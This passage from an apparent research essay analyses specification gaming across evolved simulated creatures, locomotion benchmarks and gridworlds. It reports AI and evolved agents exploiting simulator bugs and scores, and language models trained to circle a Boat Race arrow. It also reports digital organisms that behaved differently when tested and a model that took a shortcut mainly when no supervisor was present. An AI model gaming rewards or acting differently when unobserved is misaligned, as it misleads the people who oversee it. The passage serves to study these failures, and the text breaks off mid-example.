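| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | about 21,000 | 2.72 |

When ωh is small, the growth over a time t is about e^(ω²ht). Making the motion ten times faster multiplies the exponent by a hundred, while making the step ten times shorter divides it by ten. A researcher who watched slow movements would see almost nothing wrong, but a search that rewarded speed would tend to select fast ones, where the error is much larger.

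Small parts may have been the easiest to twitch. In Sims's published system, muscle strength scales with the cross-section of the parts, while mass scales with their volume. Halving every length in a creature cuts its strength to a quarter and its mass to an eighth, so its muscles can exert twice as much force per unit of mass.

The spring illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct Sims's code, which also had to handle joints, water resistance and muscles that supplied their own energy. The energy error appears with only two variables, and fixing it doesn't require changing that number. If the program updates v first and then uses the new v to update x, the energy for ω = 10 and h = 0.01 stays within about 11% of its starting value, however long the simulation runs. The spring alone is not a case of gaming, because nothing is searching for a higher score, as selection for swimming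 speed did in Sims's experiment.

Swimming speed was sensible to reward, so the fault here was in the simulator. The version Sims published used a more accurate Runge–Kutta method, which adjusts the length of each time step based on an estimate of the error. The swimmers that evolved after this fix paddled, wagged their tails, rowed with flippers or moved through the water like snakes.

### Swimmers that pushed only once

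The swimming score would have been unreliable even with accurate physics. Taylor and Massey first scored their swimmers on how far the centre of mass moved during the test. In many runs the early winners gave one strong push, drifted and slowed to a halt. They outscored most of the random creatures around them, and the population often got stuck with this strategy because no easy series of mutations led to a repeated stroke.

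The length of the test matters in cases like this. Suppose water resistance slows a drifting creature at a rate of kv², where k is a constant. If it starts at speed v₀, the distance it drifts in time t is

distance = ln(1 + kv₀t)/k

Suppose k is 1 per metre and the starting speed is 2 metres per second. The creature drifts about 3.0 metres in 10 seconds but only 4.6 metres in 50 seconds. A weak swimmer that keeps up a steady 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in 10 seconds and 10 metres in 50, so it beats the single push only in the longer test. The speeds and the value of k are invented, but Taylor and Massey did use tests of 10 to 50 simulated seconds. They suggest that longer tests might have helped in some cases. However, longer tests also made the search slower, and no finite test could guarantee that a creature would keep swimming afterwards.

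Sims had met the same problem and gave more weight to speed in the final part of the test, which apparently worked. When Taylor and Massey tried this, it helped, but the population still got stuck fairly often. They also found creatures that began the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. One alternative they tried was to score a creature by how far its least-moving body part had travelled.

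Both exploits came from the score. Taylor and Massey thought that a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but writing a very detailed one partly defeated their aim of generating creatures from a high-level description of the task. In the end, many of the creatures that evolved were snake-like swimmers, and others pushed against the water with limbs or moved like corkscrews.

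### Creatures that launched themselves

When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved that exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. The score was reasonable here too, and the flaw was in the simulator. After Sims patched the bug, several simple jumpers evolved, though they seemed less varied than his swimmers and walkers.

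Collisions are a common weak point because a simulator moves objects in steps. Two solid blocks can be apart at one step and overlapping at the next. The simulator then has to push them apart, and if it pushes too hard, they gain energy. Sims's published simulator retries with a shorter step when blocks overlap too deeply. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors.

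Taylor and Massey came to a similar view after using commercial physics software. Some of their creatures evolved movements too forceful for the software to simulate accurately at its usual time step of 0.05 seconds. Errors accumulated until the creature "exploded" and its parts flew off in random directions. A shorter step would have been more stable but slower to run. Instead, they counted the software's warnings during each test and disqualified any creature that set off too many or had already exploded. They do not report that exploding raised a creature's score, so this is evidence that searches run into unstable physics, but not a clear case of gaming.

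### Two ways to score a jump

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) introduced an algorithm that evolves bodies and neural controllers together, starting with minimal structures and gradually adding to them. Krčah used it to breed creatures for jumping, on a different simulation platform from Sims's. Lehman and colleagues describe the results of scoring the creatures in two different ways.

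Krčah first scored jumping by the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If the jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it rises from 7.5 to 14.5 centimetres during the jump, so any uniform tower more than 29 centimetres tall scores higher without moving. The simulator worked correctly, but the score measured height when Krčah wanted a gain in height.

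Krčah's second score was the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now earned nothing. But some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better, and when Krčah watched them he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. This raised the foot roughly a pole's length above the ground, so a longer pole meant a higher score.

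The second score was also flawed, because it tracked the same block throughout the test. If it had measured whichever block was lowest at each moment, the somersault would have gained very little, since the head was near the ground while the foot was high up. Sims seems to have used this approach, since he describes his own jumping score as the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. Lehman and colleagues do not report a patch after the somersault or say what evolved next.

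The somersault also shows that an exploit can depend on how a score is defined rather than on how many things it measures. Both of Krčah's scores returned a single height, and so would the corrected one, so the exploit could be removed without adding terms to the score. Only some designs could use the exploit, because it required a body that could grow tall and a muscle that could kick.

### Soft robots that shrank

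Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells, again to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator chose its time step according to the size of the robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps than robots with few cells.

Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upward to correct the overlap. This gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

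A longer time step can make this kind of error much larger. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink up to 1 millimetre into the ground in a step of 0.001 seconds, and up to 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the correcting force acts like a spring, its stored energy grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times longer can give the robot up to a hundred times as much energy without any work on its part. Real ground would resist from the first moment of contact, so the robot would have to supply that energy itself to push its way in.

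The simulator was at fault, and Cheney and colleagues patched it. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank in less. Lehman and colleagues say these changes were meant to produce more realistic results, but they do not describe the robots that evolved afterwards.

In this case evolution reached the exploit by reducing the number of cells, which left fewer positions and velocities, so the state dimension fell as the gaming appeared. The search dimension did not necessarily fall too, because the genome was a network that determined what material, if any, went in each position, and a network of the same size can describe a large or a small robot. The exploit favoured small bodies because the simulator gave them the coarser time step. A rule that gave large bodies the coarser step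 might well have favoured large ones, so the case does not show that small robots are generally easier to game.

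## What do strange gaits in locomotion benchmarks show?

A linear policy for a standard MuJoCo benchmark has a fixed number of weights because the body never changes, whereas Sims's search had no fixed number of dimensions. Some policies trained on these benchmarks hop on one leg, walk backwards or slide along on their hips. Such a gait can look like gaming when it is a good solution, or a poor one that a weak search failed to improve on.

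### How the benchmarks score a gait

Besides HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the suite includes Hopper, a torso on one leg, and Walker, a torso on two legs. Like HalfCheetah, both move only within a vertical plane. All four tasks reward forward speed and penalize effort. All except HalfCheetah also give a survival bonus at every step and end the episode if the torso leaves a permitted range. Gymnasium's default settings are as follows.

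| Task | Points per step for each m/s of forward speed | Effort penalty (multiplied by the sum of squared controls) | Survival bonus per step | The episode ends early if the torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0.1 | none | (never ends early) |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | drops below 0.7 m or tilts more than about 11° |
| Walker | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | leaves the range 0.8–2 m or tilts more than about 57° |
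| Humanoid | 1.25 | 0.1 | 5 | leaves the range 1–2 m |

None of these formulas includes how many legs the robot uses, what its arms do or which way it faces. They reward speed along one axis of the simulated world, so a Humanoid that travels back-first gets as much reward as one that faces forwards. The limits on height and tilt are the only rules about posture, so any posture the designers wanted has to be specified through them. Dharna and colleagues explain height limits mainly as an aid to training, because the limits save computing time and stop a fallen robot's thrashing from obscuring the value of the good steps it took before it fell.

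The survival bonus in the Humanoid benchmark is worth as much as moving at 4 metres per second. Mania and colleagues found that survival bonuses led their random search to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, because learning to walk involves early falls that cut off the bonus. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they reported scores.

They also objected to the score thresholds that other researchers had used as signs of success on Humanoid, including one of 5,280. A robot that stays up for the whole episode earns all but 280 of those points. If there is no penalty for effort, it can earn the rest by moving at an average of 0.22 metres per second, or about 3.4 metres over the 15 simulated seconds of an episode. The threshold came from Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, who had watched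 their policies and judged that those with such scores were proficient. Their policies may have walked well, but another policy could get the same score without doing so.

### A test for odd gaits

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) saw many different gaits in their simulated humanoid. If an odd gait came with slower learning or a lower final score, they took it as a sign of a local optimum, a solution that beats all similar ones but is not the best overall. Otherwise, they considered it an alternative solution.

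This comparison can't identify gaming because it leaves out what the designers wanted. A fuller test is whether the designers would reject the gait based on a purpose they stated before the run. If they wouldn't, the gait is valid, however strange it looks.

If the designers would reject the odd gait, the next step is to compare its score with that of the best ordinary gait under the same reward. If the odd gait scores higher, a better search will tend to find it, and this is the clearest kind of gaming. If the ordinary gait scores higher, the search got stuck. The reward for the odd gait may still be far too high, as it is for a Humanoid that stands still, but a better optimizer would move on to a higher-scoring gait.

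Researchers can also rerun the policy with a shorter time step, in a different simulator or on a real robot. If the gait's advantage disappears, it probably depended on an error in the simulated physics.

### HalfCheetah on its back

In a 2018 essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the engineer Alex Irpan described a HalfCheetah that had learned to run on its back. This can be read as gaming, because someone who chooses a body with feet and the shape of a running animal presumably wants a gait that uses the feet. A real machine that moved this way would scrape its back along the floor. The reward does not depend on posture, so the policy is not penalized for staying upside down.

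The other reading is that the gait is valid. The stated goal is speed, with no condition that the robot stay upright, so if the inverted robot is fast, it has met the goal. The objection rests on a preference for upright movement that nobody wrote down before seeing the video.

Irpan treated it as a local optimum. He guessed that the policy first learned to fall forwards, then learned that a burst of force would flip the body onto its back for slightly more reward. By then, learning to move on its back was easier than learning to get up and run. If he is right, and upright running scores higher, then the reward favours the ordinary gait and the main fault is in the search.

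Scores can help settle this, but only alongside videos. The best linear policy that Mania and colleagues trained for HalfCheetah averaged 6,722 points, which requires a speed of at least 6.7 metres per second. An inverted cheetah that scored far less would be easy to dismiss as stuck. But the reward formula does not depend on orientation, so a high score does not show which way up the robot was. HalfCheetah's back-running is therefore weak evidence against the threshold claim, even though 102 weights are enough to control the body. It counts as gaming only if the designers had asked for an upright gait. Irpan's explanation also suggests that running inverted may not even have earned more reward.

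### High scores from few weights

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested how simple a policy could be and still do well on these tasks. They tried linear policies and what they call RBF (radial basis function) policies. An RBF policy passes the readings through sine waves with fixed random settings, and training adjusts only the weights on the results. They compared both with published scores for neural networks. The table adds the best linear policies from Mania and colleagues and the minimum average speed that each of those scores implies.

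| Task | Weights in a linear policy | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | RBF, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Neural network | Linear, Mania and colleagues | Speed implied by the Mania score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 33 | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 | 2.9 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 | 6.7 m/s |
| Walker | 102 | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 | 10.4 m/s |
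| Humanoid | 6,392 | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 | 5.3 m/s |

The Humanoid count is higher than the current version's 5,916 because the older version had 376 readings. The linear policies in Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments also had one adjustable offset per torque. Mania and colleagues' scores are the best across many settings and three random seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices), so they are not typical.

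The Walker policy, which had 102 weights, averaged 10.4 metres per second, about the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record. Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policy for the same body had slightly more adjustable numbers but reached only about 4.2 metres per second, so extra search dimensions can't explain the difference.

A strange gait may be due to the simulator's approximations, as Recht's remark in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* suggests. Mania and colleagues warned that one algorithm might beat another by exploiting quirks of the simulator. But the score alone is not enough to establish this, since the motors may simply be too strong. Rajeswaran and colleagues noted that most of the tasks are easy for a robot with enough power. When they changed the robots' mass and joint strength to make them less powerful, the motion looked more realistic. To tell strong motors from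 faulty physics, someone would have to rerun the policy in a more accurate simulation.

### Humanoids that hop, swirl and walk backwards

Mania and colleagues ran their search on Humanoid with 100 random seeds. Some of the resulting policies hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. All the policies were linear, so a strange gait doesn't require a complicated network.

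These gaits appeared on the seeds where training was slower, which by Heess and colleagues' criterion suggests local optima more than alternative solutions. Mania and colleagues also distinguish seeds that would eventually lead to high rewards from seeds on which the search settles into locally optimal behaviour, but they do not report a separate score for each gait. Nothing indicates that hopping or swirling earned more reward than ordinary running, so these are not clear cases of a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

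Of the strange gaits, walking backwards comes closest to gaming in how it conflicts with the designer's purpose, since most people who ask for forward walking expect the robot to face the way it is going. It also shows that a reward can leave an attribute unspecified, here the direction the robot faces, without pushing it to an extreme. If a humanoid can move nearly as fast backwards as forwards, chance events early in training may decide which way it faces.

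### Gaits that fail after a small push

The policies Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on the standard tasks had a different fault. Walker could walk very well if it began upright and close to its normal stride, but a small push made it fall over, and it couldn't get up. The swimming robot in the same suite couldn't return to its original heading if something turned it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the way the benchmarks begin and end their episodes. The robots always start in nearly the same position, and ending episodes early removes most of their experience of being off balance. In the researchers' new versions, Walker sometimes started flat on the ground and episodes did not end early. In place of the height limit, the reward for Walker and Hopper subtracted three times the squared difference between the torso's height and a desired height. Both robots then learned to get up before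 moving on. When the robots were pushed for half a second in tests, varied starting positions in training were important for the best results, although the training had included no pushes.

The larger policies did do better on the new Walker task. A policy with 500 sine-wave features (3,000 weights) scored best, and a neural network came second. The linear policy could get up and move forwards, but its gait was less efficient. A larger search dimension therefore helped the policy do more of what the designers wanted.

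The score doesn't measure fragility, so resistance to pushes is an omitted attribute. But this differs from the gaming in Sims's evolved towers, which scored well by falling, because there is no evidence that being easy to knock over raised Walker's score. Walker had seldom been in the states where it failed, and nothing in training required it to handle them.

### More joints and looser rewards

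The best support for the gradient claim in this group of experiments comes from Heess and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained three bodies in MuJoCo to cross courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. The two-legged walker had six powered joints and moved only in a vertical plane, and the four-legged robot had eight and moved in three dimensions. Both learned similar skills across random seeds. The humanoid had 21 powered joints, and its results varied far more and included what they call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". They attributed this to its relatively large number of degrees of freedom, which they said made it prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification or get stuck in local optima.

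A body with more joints plausibly has more ways to reach the same speed, but an unusual gait doesn't necessarily exploit the reward. Heess and colleagues don't report how many gaits exploited the reward and how many were simply stuck. They observed that some differences between gaits were associated with learning speed and final score, while others were not.

The bodies also had different rewards. The walker's was

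reward = 10 × speed + 0.5 × uprightness − |height − 1.2| − (10 if height is below 0.3) − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques)

where uprightness runs from 1 to −1 and height is the torso's height above the feet in metres. For the humanoid it was

reward = speed, up to a limit − 0.005 × (squared horizontal speed) − 0.05 × (distance from the centre line)² − 0.02 × (sum of squared torques) + 0.02

with the limit usually at 4 metres per second. The humanoid's formula has no term for posture at all, so the body with the most joints also had the least guidance about how to hold itself.

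This difference should not be exaggerated. In the walker's formula, the robot loses one point for turning from upright to upside down, which it can recover by moving just 0.1 metres per second faster. The penalty for dropping below 0.3 metres is ten times as large, so it is more likely to matter. Unlike the planar walker, a humanoid also has arms and can fall sideways. The comparison fits the gradient claim, but it doesn't isolate the number of joints as the cause.

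Heess and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the termination rule, as well as to the reward, the algorithm and the initial weights. They tried two termination rules for the humanoid. One ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. If the first rule uses straight-line distance, it would let a humanoid stretched out flat continue, while the second would end the episode.

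Heess and colleagues also hypothesised that peculiar gaits might work only in a narrow setting, so that varied terrain would favour more general skills. In their tests, walkers and four-legged robots trained on hurdles coped better with some changes in friction, slope or motor strength than those trained on flat ground. These tests measured robustness, not gaming, but the results are a reason to doubt that a more complex environment always makes a simple reward less adequate.

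### Moving without feet

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, used a quality-diversity search. It divides possible behaviours into cells and looks for the best policy in each one, whereas most optimizers look for a single policy with the highest score. For the humanoid, they defined the cells by the share of time that each foot touches the ground. One jumping gait, for example, had the left foot down 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

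The humanoid had 227 readings and 17 controls in the Brax simulator. Its policy network had two layers of 128 units and about 47,900 adjustable weights. The search for variety did not reduce the top score. Its best policy scored 9,677, compared with 9,651 for a standard algorithm that optimized only for reward.

Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had assumed no humanoid could move with a foot contact of zero for both feet. They later removed the termination height to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground.

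A change to the rule for when an episode ends allowed this gait. It did not require a larger body or network, so the case supports exploitability as a cause more than dimensionality. Dharna and colleagues group it with cases where agents exploited bugs in a physics engine, but sliding on the hips does not need a bug, and the account mentions only the missing height limit.

Whether the hip glide counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Batra and colleagues removed the limit to see what the search would find, and a search for varied gaits succeeds when it fills a cell that people thought was empty, so for them the glide was a valid and surprising answer. It would be a failure for someone who wanted a walking robot and had forgotten to set the limit. A quality-diversity search keeps the best policy it finds in each cell, even if policies in other cells score much higher. The account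 gives no score for the glide, so it is also unclear whether an ordinary reward-maximizing search would choose it over running.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes an earlier case with a six-legged robot. They used simulation to build a map of about 13,000 gaits with six dimensions, one for how much each foot touched the ground. The search found a gait with no foot contact. Lehman and colleagues recount that the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

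The six dimensions of this map describe the kinds of behaviour that the experimenters wanted to cover. They do not measure the size of the policy, the environment or the set of things the designers wanted. The humanoid's map had only two such dimensions, and the search also found a way for the humanoid to move without using its feet.

Elbow-walking can reasonably be counted as valid, because the map was meant to help a robot recover from damage, and a robot with broken feet might well benefit from a gait that doesn't use them. When the real robot's performance drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures the result, repeating this until a gait achieves more than 90% of the best performance predicted for any gait in the map. The procedure also guards against simulator errors, since it treats a gait's predicted performance as uncertain until the real robot has tried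 it.

Designers sometimes ask for strange movements. In *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026), a miniature humanoid uses its hands, knees and elbows to crawl under chairs and climb over knee-high walls. The designers chose the key poses manually. The movement is valid because they planned it and it usually works on a real robot, though an observer who saw only the motion might think it exploited a carelessly designed reward.

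### Rewards that include posture

Later benchmarks have made posture a larger part of the reward. *HumanoidBench* (2024) includes a task in which a humanoid climbs up and down stairs. Its reward multiplies several terms, each of which is at its maximum within a desired range and shrinks outside it. One term rewards moving forward at 1 metre per second, another rewards keeping the torso upright, and two more reward keeping the head at least 1.2 metres above each foot.

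In Heess and colleagues' reward formula for the walker, the terms are added together, so a little more speed compensates for being upside down. In the stair task, the terms are multiplied. If a robot slides along with its head near the level of its feet, two of the terms are very small, which keeps the whole product small however fast it goes. Speeds above 1 metre per second also add no extra reward. The stair formula still has no term for what the arms do, so a humanoid could flail them if that helped it to balance.

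This kind of repair adds more of what the designers want to the reward without making the robot simpler. It does not fix errors in the simulated physics, which still appear in recent work. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* reports that movements with a lot of contact, such as climbing over a wall, sometimes succeed in simulation but fail on the real robot, because the simulator only approximates contact. Nobody showed that the search had benefited from this error, so it is not an example of gaming, but a search for faster or higher climbing could still find movements that work only in the simulator.

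## How few variables can a system have and still be gamed?

Hopper has the smallest controller of the walking robots, a linear policy with 33 weights. Researchers have found exploits in systems described by far fewer numbers. In the smallest decision problems, anyone can list the policies and check the scores by hand.

### An aircraft brake with one control

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the braking pressure on them. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were creating forces so large that the simulator sometimes couldn't store the numbers, which rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The score penalized stress on the aircraft,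 the cable and the pilot, so a recorded force of zero brought no penalty.

In the braking problem from Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), two numbers, mass and speed, define each test landing. After every 10 metres of cable, the program reads how much cable has run out and how fast the drum is turning, along with a few quantities such as average speed or elapsed time. It returns one number, the pressure for the next 10 metres. The score adds up penalties on four criteria: where the plane stops, the force on the cable, the force on the plane's hook and the deceleration. Feldt's follow-up, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), calls the application small, with "a low-dimensional input space".

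Proper braking was much harder to evolve than the overflow. Each of the 80 runs in the 1998 experiments used 1,000 programs and 200 generations. The best programs from these runs failed an average of 13% of 10,000 test landings, and the best of all failed about 4%. The programs contained about 100 elements on average, and their size had almost no correlation with their failure rate. Feldt warned that the environment evaluating the programs must be free of errors because it is a single point of failure for all of them.

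The overflow is a flaw in the simulator that depends on only one variable, the braking force. Adding more readings or criteria would not have removed it unless one of them happened to detect the impossible force.

### Tests with a pattern in them

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to tell food from poison. The researchers reassigned food and poison at random in each generation, so evolution couldn't build in the answers and each network had to learn them from the reward or punishment that followed eating. Lehman and colleagues recount that some high-performing networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

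The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing its most recent result, without identifying the object in front of it. This requires remembering one yes-or-no fact. The intended solution requires remembering at least one for each kind of object whose status the network has to learn, so the exploit was simpler than the intended solution. Ellefsen and colleagues fixed the problem by randomizing the order, which would make the alternating rule right only about half the time.

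Charles Ofria's digital organisms exploited a test in a different way. They were self-copying programs that ran and copied faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without their also evolving to copy faster. He set the system to pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise.

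The isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. Copying rates still rose, because organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

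The first exploit only requires distinguishing the familiar inputs from all others. But the organisms' programs may have been long, so this case is stronger evidence that a flaw can be simple than that a small search can find it.

### A surprise from four weights

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's robots had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights that linked the sensors to the wheel speeds. If each sensor connects to each wheel, there are four weights, the same number as in a linear policy for cart-pole.

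A well-known way to make such a robot drive towards a light is to have the left sensor drive the right wheel and the right sensor drive the left wheel, so that the robot always turns towards the brighter side. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find this design. Their robots reached the light, but some reversed into it and others spun towards it in a series of loops.

Spinning was common because a very large share of the possible weights produced it, while the textbook design occupied a tiny share. The geometry of a two-wheeled robot makes this plausible. If the wheels are a distance w apart and turn at steady speeds a and b, with a greater than b, the robot follows a circle of radius

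radius = (w/2) × (a + b)/(a − b)

If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and one turns 10% faster than the other, the path is a circle with a radius of about 1 metre. If one turns twice as fast as the other, the radius is 15 centimetres. The path is nearly straight only when the wheels turn at nearly the same speed.

The spinning robots reached the light, which was their task, so they were not gaming anything. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, was less affected by differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The case shows that a search over just four adjustable numbers can surprise the people who set it up. It also suggests that the share of the search space a behaviour occupies may matter more than the number of dimensions.

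### Rewards for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Learning both at once is hard, so they used shaping, which rewards the learner for steps in the right direction. In the usual account, the agent at first earned reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

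A simplified version of the task leaves out balance and has only three variables, the bicycle's two coordinates and its heading. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. If the agent instead rides in a circle of radius r that doesn't contain the goal, it gets 2r metres closer during one part of each lap and moves 2r metres away during the rest. It therefore earns 2r points for every 2πr metres it rides, or about 0.32 points per metre. This is a lower rate than riding straight, but the agent can keep circling indefinitely. If later points count as much as early ones, circling overtakes the direct route after about 3.1 kilometres.

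Deducting 1 point for each metre the bicycle retreats removes the exploit, because the gains and losses on any closed loop then cancel. This fix doesn't change the number of variables the bicycle has, and the designers still want only one thing from its route.

AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small tasks that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes an even simpler case. In Boat Race, an agent moves around a looped track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by repeatedly stepping off an arrow and back onto it. Each task has an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want.

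Suppose the track is a ring of eight tiles, so the only state variable is the agent's position, from 1 to 8. Four of the tiles have arrows. The agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point for every step. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps, and going back and forth over one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Both average half a point per step, so the observed reward does not favor laps. If the hidden reward is 1 point for each step forwards and −1 for each step back, laps earn 1 point per step and going back and forth earns nothing.

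### Language models on a small grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text so that language models could play them. This keeps the states and goals small but makes the search dimension huge. The prompt showed the grid, identified the symbol the model controlled and listed the available moves, but didn't explain the goal, the reward or the safety issue. Each model had access to its last four steps, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps.

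Four existing models played without any training on the tasks. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward using GRPO, which samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and strengthens whatever led to above-average scores in the group. The table shows results for Boat Race and Absent Supervisor. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid the shortcut either way.

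| Model | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained on the task | −19.0 | −14.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, untrained | −19.9 | −9.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, trained | about 22 | about 0 | about 25 (two of three runs) | about 10 (two of three runs) |
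| Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, trained | about 22 | about 0 | about 40 | about 25 |

Çağatan and Zhao's evidence that specification gaming emerges without training on the task is weaker than it looks. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth, but it earned less than half as much observed reward as the Thinking model, which completed laps. The Instruct model's observed score was negative, so it was hardly exploiting the reward. In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present.

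Some of the models may have scored low only because they hadn't been told what to do. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling the Instruct model to complete laps, and its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That closes a little over half of the gap with the Thinking model, which had no such instruction. A high hidden score can also be accidental. In a task about accepting interruption, the Thinking model scored well because it misidentified the tile that could shut it down as an item to collect and walked onto it.

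Before training, the small models scored near the minimum on the tasks and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. After training on Boat Race, models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all went back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. The models were competent enough to find a source of reward immediately, so they never tried a full lap. But the Thinking model's nearly perfect laps earned only 24 points, so a trained model that discovered laps would have gained little by switching. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum observed score at about 50, but they base this on the original benchmark, whose episodes were longer. Laps and the exploit earn nearly the same reward, and better exploration can't fix that.

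Several remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a method that gives credit to individual steps, failed to stop the models from settling on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. The shortcut earns a higher observed reward when the supervisor is away.

The larger model may have learned to exploit the supervisor's absence more precisely. Suppose the shortcut carries a 30-point penalty, the supervisor is present half the time, and either route earns about 40 points before penalties. An agent that always takes the shortcut would then average 25 in observed reward and 10 in hidden reward, like the model with 7 billion weights. An agent that takes it only when unsupervised would average 40 and 25, like the model with 14 billion. On this reading, the larger model was gaming the task more clearly but also doing better by the designers' standard. The gap between observed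 and hidden reward was about 15 points for both models.

These results give little support to the claim that gaming increases with search dimension. The smallest model already found the Boat Race exploit, so increasing the number of weights more than ninefold didn't introduce it. The increase coincided with higher hidden scores in Absent Supervisor. However, the largest model's runs on these two tasks stopped before training fully converged, and larger models are also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of weights.

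In Island Navigation, another gridworld, the smaller models walked into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the 1-point penalty for each further step. This resembles gaming but isn't, because the observed reward in this task is also the designers' measure. Reaching the goal earns much more, and one run of the largest model did reach it, so the others had learned a poor solution.

### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

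Boat Race has a reward that an agent can raise without doing what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is impossible. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem covers agents that can use any stochastic policy, which chooses each action with some probability. For these agents, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

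An example with one state and three actions shows why. The true rewards for the actions are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0. The proxy ranks the actions correctly but badly undervalues the second one.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always action 3 | 0 | 0 |
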